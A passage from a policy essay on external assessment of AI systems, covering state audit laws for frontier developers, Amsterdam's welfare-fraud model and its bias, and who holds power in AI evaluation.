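- The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. The developer can make it read them on the premises and restrict copying and note-taking.
- The report must name the people who did the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest and explain their methods.

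These rules remove the crudest incentives, but the developer still chooses the auditor and can choose another the next year. The audit also checks only whether the developer complied with the law's framework and reporting requirements, not whether a model is safe. For example, a developer might promise in its framework to run one weak test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. If the developer runs that test, the auditor can report that it kept its promise, even though a better test would have revealed the danger.

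The developer receives the full report and has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It makes the redactions itself, for reasons such as trade secrets or public safety, and must describe what kind of information it removed and why. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also get the redacted copy. The Act exempts any unredacted copy they hold from public-records requests, so its drafters seem to have expected officials to obtain one sometimes. But the Act gives officials no clear right to demand one.

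An external assessor gains less, though the published reports will show what a developer's auditor examined, which might help a researcher decide what to test next. All three states also let members of the public report a "critical safety incident", but in Illinois and New York officials must review developers' reports and only "may" review those from the public. The pharmacist in the earlier invented example could not use this channel, because the dosing error doesn't pose a catastrophic risk as these laws define it.

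None of the three laws gives an external assessor access to a model. Only the state attorneys general can seek civil penalties, which in Illinois and New York are at most $1 million for a first violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that California lets some employees sue over retaliation. Illinois also protects employees who report dangers, but only those responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents, so an outside auditor who reported a danger could not rely on that protection.

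| | Illinois | New York | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must an outsider assess the developer? | Yes, every year from 2028 | No | No |
| Who chooses any outside assessor? | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| What does the public see? | A redacted audit report, plus the developer's summaries | The developer's summaries | The developer's summaries |
| What does an external assessor gain? | Published material and a channel for reporting incidents | The same, without the audit report | The same, without the audit report |

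Outsiders and companies both helped shape the Illinois bill. An early version included so little about auditors that John Curran, the Republican leader in the state senate, thought his next-door neighbour could become one. Lawmakers then added requirements requested by the state's emergency management agency, Senate Republicans, the developer Anthropic and Secure AI, a non-profit that campaigns for AI regulation. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI supported the bill.

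The technology industry was divided. TechNet, a trade group, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. A coalition of start-ups said audits would be too expensive for companies with few lawyers. The revenue threshold resolves most of the start-ups' objection for now, although the coalition predicted that more companies would cross it as AI grew. TechNet's objection is harder to dismiss, because auditors are supposed to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", and none yet exist for frontier AI safety.

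New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026), a bill introduced in July, would fix some of the weaknesses in the Illinois law. The verifier, not the developer, would publish the summary. The verifier would also check whether the developer's redactions were lawful and whether the developer's public statements about risk matched the findings. State officials could inspect the full report. From 2029, developers could hire only state-accredited verifiers, and the state could bar a verifier's employees from going straight to a job with a developer. Developers would still choose and pay their verifiers, and the public could not request the full report.

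California may go further. Its legislature recently created a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, alongside its voluntary scheme for independent verification organizations. In November 2026 the state recommended compulsory independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026), but this would not bind any developer until the legislature acted. The governor now plans an order that would let agencies prepare for new safety rules before they pass (Wolffe, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, 2026).

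Congress is considering similar ideas. A bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act would have the federal government license the organizations that audit large developers, according to DLA Piper (2026). Another proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would place outside evaluators inside the companies.

### Rules in twenty other jurisdictions

Most governments have to deal with models built by companies elsewhere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no leading AI developer. It examines their rules on assessing serious risks, evaluating and verifying models, prohibiting dangerous uses, and reporting incidents.

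Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions in the study had provisions in at least three areas. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and the rest were in documents such as strategies, guidance and draft bills. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction legally required model developers to have their models evaluated.

Several governments have set up bodies to test AI, but Schwab and colleagues found that almost none has the power to act on its findings. Britain's AI Security Institute lacks this power and needs companies' permission to test their models. These bodies can still inform ministers and the public. In Bovens's terms, however, they are assessors without a forum that can hold developers to account, so a developer can ignore findings it dislikes.

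Counting provisions gives a sentence in a national strategy the same weight as an article of a statute, even though one well-enforced law may do more than ten recommendations. This makes the situation look better than it is, so the low share of binding rules is probably the most reliable finding. A small country also has a reason to be cautious, because a developer could withdraw its model from a minor market more easily than change it.

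### Warnings about badly designed audits

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American policy group, supports outside assessment but thinks a poorly designed system could do harm. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that such a system could overlook the main causes of risk, neglect the most serious harms to people, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites Local Law 144 as an example of a law too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

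CDT has also warned of capture, in which assessors come to serve the companies they assess, and of "regulatory moats", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). A moat forms when a rule costs so much to follow that it keeps out smaller competitors. A $2 million audit would take 0.4% of a company's annual revenue if that revenue were $500 million, but 20% if it were $10 million. The state laws avoid this by exempting smaller developers. A similar moat could form around auditors if only a few large consulting firms could afford accreditation, which would exclude small non-profits and university teams.

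A further concern is that the industry's proposals mostly address catastrophic risk. The three state laws have the same focus, so a hiring tool that rejected thousands of qualified Black women would fall outside all three, although it might break discrimination law. The harms that CDT worries about are also the ones outsiders have been best at finding, as the work on face recognition and housing adverts showed. If "AI audit" comes to mean only a check for catastrophic risk, companies could point to a clean report when critics raise other problems.

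Miranda Bogen, who directs CDT's AI Governance Lab, co-wrote research on biased delivery of Facebook adverts from outside the company and later worked on responsible AI at Meta. She argues that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". New York City's experience supports her argument, since an audit there could reveal a bad ratio and nobody would have to act on it.

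There is still a good case for keeping official audits narrow and leaving them to professionals. A financial auditor checks a company's accounts against known rules and doesn't decide whether the company is good for society. Two competent auditors should therefore reach similar conclusions, and a regulator can punish one who approves false accounts. An AI auditor asked whether a model is "safe" has no comparable rules to apply. The auditor could defend almost any verdict, so the company could hire whichever auditor was most lenient.

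Some of the work also needs rare skills and tight security. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by the leading developers, points out that few outside organizations can yet carry out rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models. Its members benefit if lawmakers believe this, but CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) also calls it "notoriously difficult" to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know. A law that required hundreds of broad audits now would probably produce many poor ones.

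Someone other than the developer can choose professional auditors. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objects that safety claims about AI rest entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies selected. This is a fair description of the formal assessments that companies cite, but it overlooks the many journalists and academics who test AI systems without permission. The federation proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators independently.

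The case for narrow audits is much weaker when the regulated company sets their scope. Local Law 144 required clearly defined ratios that any competent statistician could calculate. It failed mainly because employers could decide that the law didn't apply to them and the city rarely checked. Illinois avoids the first mistake by defining covered developers by computing power and revenue, which are fairly easy to verify.

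Even a well-run narrow audit will miss faults that nobody thought to include in the law, so external assessors need their own way to reach officials. Illinois and New York already have such a channel, and could make it more useful by letting people report more kinds of harm and by requiring officials to review reports from the public as well as from developers.

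## Who bears the costs and who holds the authority

Many people who help to assess AI systems contribute time, knowledge and sometimes their own data, while others choose what to test and whether to act on the results. These contributors are in a similar position to someone who reports a fault to a regulator and has no say in what the regulator does next.

### Being consulted and being able to decide

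The best-known account of this difference comes from American city planning. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein (1969) examined federal programmes that were supposed to involve poor residents in improving their neighbourhoods. She ranked the ways officials involved residents on a ladder of eight rungs, by how much power residents had over the result.

| Group | Rungs, from the bottom up | What residents can do |
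|---|---|---|
| Non-participation | Manipulation, therapy | Lend their names to a plan, or receive lessons in how to behave |
| Tokenism | Informing, consultation, placation | Hear about a plan, comment on it, or advise from a minority of seats |
| Citizen power | Partnership, delegated power, citizen control | Negotiate with officials, outvote them, or run the programme |

In New Haven, Connecticut, officials held a large meeting about a plan that residents had not helped to write, asked for a show of hands on items such as a health clinic, and described this as participation in planning. Residents in Philadelphia won more say by threatening to protest against the city's application for federal money. They rewrote the application's section on their own role, and the city submitted their version word for word. It gave their organization five of the eleven seats on the planning committee and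 more than $20,000 a month, partly to hire its own staff.

Arnstein acknowledged that the real world might need 150 rungs, and that neither residents nor officials all think alike. Later critics objected to the ladder itself. Collins and Ison (2006), in *Dare we jump off Arnstein's ladder?*, argue that it treats anything short of citizen control as a failure, even if the participants are content. They worked on water management, where people often disagree about what the problem is and have to work that out together before anyone can usefully take control. Tritter and McCallum, in *The snakes and ladders of user involvement*, make a related objection in health care, that the ladder measures only power, when a patient may want a better service without wanting to run the hospital.

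The critics are right that a higher rung isn't always better. A pharmacist who reports a chatbot's dosing error probably wants a fix, not a seat on the company's board. But the ladder still helps in asking who can change a particular decision and who can stop it. People who join an assessment hoping to stop a system need to know beforehand if they can only comment on it.

### Twelve African projects

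Someone who decides what to test may still be unable to run the test. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, November 2026) sets out four dimensions for examining this: power, access, adequacy and independence.

They divide power into two parts. Design authority is control over what to test and how to score it. Infrastructure authority is control over the computers, data, money and model access that the test needs. The second dimension, access, covers how evaluators can use these resources, on what terms and for how long. Adequacy is whether the test is rigorous and suits the setting where people will use the system. Independence means evaluators can choose what to test, publish the results and repeat the work without anyone's approval.

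Adan and colleagues applied this framework to twelve projects from 2022 to 2025 that evaluated AI for African languages, institutions or users.

| Who held design authority | Who held infrastructure authority | Projects | Independence of the African participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | Outsiders | 3 | None in one; not assessed in two |
| Shared | Outsiders | 1 | Minimal |
| Africans | Outsiders | 3 | Partial |
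| Africans | Shared | 1 | Partial |
| Africans | Africans | 2 | High |
| Africans | Nobody, because they ran no models | 2 | Limited to their own critique or analysis |

African researchers who designed a test but did not control the infrastructure it ran on were only partly independent. The Masakhane research community, for example, translated two English tests into six African languages to create the Uhura benchmark. It ran the tests on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through the companies' interfaces, using free credits from OpenAI. Masakhane could publish what it liked, but either company could have ended the work by withdrawing access.

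The finding is partly true by definition, as Adan and colleagues point out, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. It also depends on their coding, since they treat a charitable grant as under the evaluator's control while it lasts, but not a technology company's credits. This helps explain why Sunbird AI, a Ugandan group that used about 20 hours of computing time paid for by a foundation, received the top rating even though it would have to stop if the grant ran out.

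Expensive hardware is not always the obstacle. In one project, hospitals in five African countries supplied fetal ultrasound scans to test a model built in Barcelona. The analysis ran on a single ordinary graphics card, which an African university could plausibly have bought. Ten co-authors from African institutions received credit for collecting images, but none had a documented role in the design or analysis.

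### Kenya's role in the joint government tests

The same division of work appears among governments. An international network of AI safety institutes, whose members include Britain, Singapore and the United States, has published three joint tests of AI models. Adan and colleagues recorded what each of the ten member institutes did in these tests. In every test, the institutes that led the work also ran the models.

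Kenya is the network's only African member. In the second test, in February 2025, its staff checked chatbot answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis for that language. Singapore ran the models on its own platform and wrote the instructions for judging the answers. Both models in the multilingual part were open, so anyone with enough computing power could have downloaded and run them, and Kenya did not need an AI company's permission to take part.

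Kenya had a larger role by the third test, in July 2025. Its staff brought local risks into the exercise by writing ten new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation. Singapore again ran the tasks and led the analysis. Of the four institutes that contributed to the design without leading, Kenya's was the only one with no record of running a model.

This arrangement also affected the scoring. AI models marked many of the answers and, depending on the model, disagreed with human reviewers 15% to 41% of the time. In most risk categories, disagreement was greatest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan reviewers were well placed to notice bad marking in Kiswahili, but they had no control over the AI models.

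Suppose Kenya's institute wanted to test a new chatbot on its fraud tasks next month. It has the tasks, a permanent team and a mandate lasting several years, but there is no public record that it has its own computing resources or the right to reuse the tools from the joint test. It might have to wait for another joint test and hope that the leaders included its tasks.

Kenya may have been happy with its role. There is no record of Canada, a much richer country, running models in any of the three tests either, and both countries might have chosen to specialize in languages. The published reports describe the leaders' work most fully, so they may omit some of what Kenya did. Adan and colleagues recommend giving every participant direct access to the models and a part of the test to lead. That seems sensible, and a country that preferred to do only the language work could decline.

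### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam gave the people affected by an AI system an early chance to comment on it. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to help select welfare applications for investigation. More than half of the city's investigations were finding nothing wrong, and officials hoped to investigate fewer honest applicants.

Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how Amsterdam followed nearly all the usual advice on responsible AI. Its developers chose a type of model whose reasoning people can inspect, and left out gender, nationality and postcodes. The city consulted its data-protection officer, a privacy commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved.

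It also consulted the Participation Council, a 15-member body of benefit recipients and their advocates. In March 2022, after three meetings, the council advised the city to stop. It had three main objections, according to the city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam:

- Treating characteristics such as age as signs of risk was discriminatory.
- Processing so much personal data was out of proportion to the problem, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.
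- The city was using algorithms on its citizens' data without enough transparency or democratic control.

The developers removed age and some other variables but continued the project. On Arnstein's ladder, the council's role was tokenism, since it could advise but officials kept the power to decide, although its advice did change the model. Elected city councillors had even less influence. They learned about the pilot only in the month it was due to start.

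The city had trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. When it tried the model on recent applications in 2022, it found bias. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the figures. The city's measure of fairness for each group was

false positive share = people wrongly flagged ÷ all applicants in the group

The share was 17.7% for applicants without Dutch nationality and 13.7% for those with it. But when the model flagged someone, it was wrong 39.6% of the time for Dutch nationals and 33.3% of the time for others. As with COMPAS, the two measures showed different groups faring worse. The city chose the first measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

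To reduce the bias, developers changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave less weight to mistakes by applicants with non-Western nationalities and more to mistakes by those with Western nationalities, and did the reverse for applications with no problems. This nearly closed the gap between the two groups, but the model became less fair to full-time parents, whom the city had not included in its bias analysis.

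In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model to test whether it was fair and whether it worked better than caseworkers. This time women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than others. The model also led to more investigations but did not find problem applications at a noticeably higher rate, according to Lighthouse Reports. The city's own summary on openresearch.amsterdam is more favorable, describing fewer false positives and better performance but an inconclusive analysis of bias. Lighthouse published the figures behind its account, so readers can check them.

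A pilot of this size can easily leave doubt about bias. If the model had wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women, women's risk of a false flag would be 22% higher, but chance could plausibly produce that gap, so the city could not show whether the model discriminated. Chance would be a less likely explanation for the same percentage gap if false flags were more common.

Alderman Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023, 20 months after the Participation Council had asked the city to do so. The city council agreed the following April. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The Participation Council ceased to exist in 2024.

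This seems a strong argument for giving benefit recipients a veto, but if the project had stopped in March 2022, the city might never have measured bias among its caseworkers. While testing the model, it also checked the caseworkers and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Council member Anke van der Vliet said her group had always known the old system was discriminatory. The city then went back to that system and has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias.

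Van der Vliet and other advocates wanted the city to work on different problems, such as benefits that had not kept up with the cost of living. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Nobody could raise that idea by commenting on which variables Smart Check should use. In May 2026 a Dutch state commission came closer to the council's view, urging the government to stop using large-scale data analysis to profile citizens for fraud (NL Times, *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt*, 2026).

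### How companies involve people

Companies rarely go as far as Amsterdam did. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) compared official advice on involving people in AI development with what companies do. The advice came from 56 guidance documents by 29 organizations, including the United Nations and Amnesty International. Twenty-six of the organizations hoped participation would shift some power over decisions to the people affected.

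They then surveyed 130 people who work on AI, asking each mostly about one particular system, and interviewed ten of them. The most common reason for involving outsiders was to understand their needs, which 58% selected. Only 11% selected giving the people affected some control. Although 28% said their system affected the general public, only 4% had involved the public in developing it, or at most about one in seven of those whose systems affected the public.

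Companies mostly brought people in late, to try out a prototype or check that the product was easy to use. None of the ten interviewees had worked with users or other affected people to decide what the system was for, and nearly all said managers had decided this. Eight said their company's commercial interests could conflict with what people told them. One had warned managers about a serious risk to a vulnerable group and found that the managers cared only about the company's reputation.

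About three-quarters of the survey participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, so the percentages may not represent the industry. The interviewees volunteered and tended to favour involving more people. If anything, that would make their employers look more open than average.

University and government projects have similar limits. Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2021) reviewed 56 publications and interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners for *Stakeholder Participation in AI*. They found that the people in charge nearly always decided who could take part and how. Some public agencies were legally required to use an AI tool, so participants could discuss only how to use it, not whether to. Some projects saved time by using substitutes for the people affected. In one, teachers imagined how children would respond. In another, a participant trained a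 model to vote on their behalf, and it would keep voting the same way even if the participant changed their mind.

### What it costs to take part

Participation takes time, and the people with the most at stake often have little to spare. Some of the residents Arnstein described attended three to five meetings a week. Most did not know they could claim expenses such as babysitting and bus fares. One woman complained that the person surveying her earned $3 an hour while her own washing didn't get done.

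Paying participants does not have to be expensive. If each of the 15 members of Amsterdam's council had spent nine hours in meetings about Smart Check and nine hours preparing, they would have spent 270 hours in total. Paying them €20 an hour would have cost €5,400, or about 1% of what the city spent on the project. Hiring a data scientist for the council would have cost more, but perhaps no more than Deloitte's contract.

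Skills are harder to pay for. *Advocating for AI Accountability and Governance* reports a survey of campaign groups by CIVICUS, a global alliance of such organizations. Only 17% of respondents said their organization tried to influence how others develop, use or regulate AI, though about a third would like to. A respondent in Nigeria said the country had too few experts who could test a company's system for bias, so campaigners could not credibly challenge the company.

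More money would help with training and staff, but not with secrecy. In the survey, 45% cited a lack of openness about when and how organizations use AI, and 38% cited developers' failure to explain how their systems work. Groups in poorer countries also struggle with travel costs, visas and meetings held only in English.

Groups that question whether to use AI at all may find it especially hard to raise money. Disha Verma of the Tech Global Institute, who works on AI in India, told CIVICUS that there was plenty of money for groups that wanted to make AI safer in partnership with companies or the government, but that it disappeared when a group suggested policing or welfare might not need AI. This is one person's experience, but Amsterdam's benefit recipients raised the same kind of objection, and a company selling AI has little reason to fund groups that raise it.

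Assessing AI systems can endanger participants' health or safety. In the South Korean red-teaming study, people who tried to provoke insults about their own group became markedly more distressed. *Time* reported in 2023 that Kenyan workers had earned less than $2 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for a contractor to OpenAI, and that some described lasting trauma. These workers were helping to build a safety filter rather than assessing a product, but people who test chatbots for dangerous answers can see similar material. Organizers can limit the harm by screening participants, letting them stop without losing pay and providing counselling. In repressive countries, campaigners who question how the government uses AI also risk official retaliation.

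### Is token participation worse than none?

Participation without power can leave people worse off than if nobody had asked them. They may spend months on a committee that they could have spent on a lawsuit or a press campaign, and get nothing for it. The organizer can then claim to have heard every side, whereas if it had consulted nobody, critics could point that out. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) calls this kind of superficial involvement "participation-washing".

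Yet Arnstein called such participation an "empty ritual" and also found that it could lead to something better. About 15 of the first 75 cities in the Model Cities programme came to share significant power with residents. All but one did so because residents demanded it. Earlier sham consultations had made these residents angry enough to make demands, and they had also learned how the process worked. The other 60 or so cities had not shared much power, so frustration alone was not enough. Arnstein didn't compare these cities with similar ones that had consulted nobody, so her evidence cannot show whether tokenism helped or hindered residents overall.

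Limited participation can also improve a decision directly. Planners in Denver wanted to teach poor residents to be better shoppers because local shops overcharged them. Residents explained that those shops also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the two sides agreed to set up new credit services instead. Amsterdam's council got variables removed from Smart Check and left a written objection that journalists could later quote. Kenya's staff went from checking answers to writing tasks in five months, and they will keep that experience even if someone else runs the next test.

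Token participation is therefore not always worse than none. It is most likely to be worse when participants are unpaid, cannot publish their disagreement and have no other way to apply pressure. A group with a public voice can use a weak position on a committee to gather information, and can leave if the organizer ignores it, as Reporters Without Borders left the drafting of the European code. A small charity whose departure nobody would notice has less leverage. Before joining, it could ask for its expenses, the right to publish a dissent and a written answer to each recommendation. If the organizer refused all three, the charity would have good reason to use its time elsewhere.
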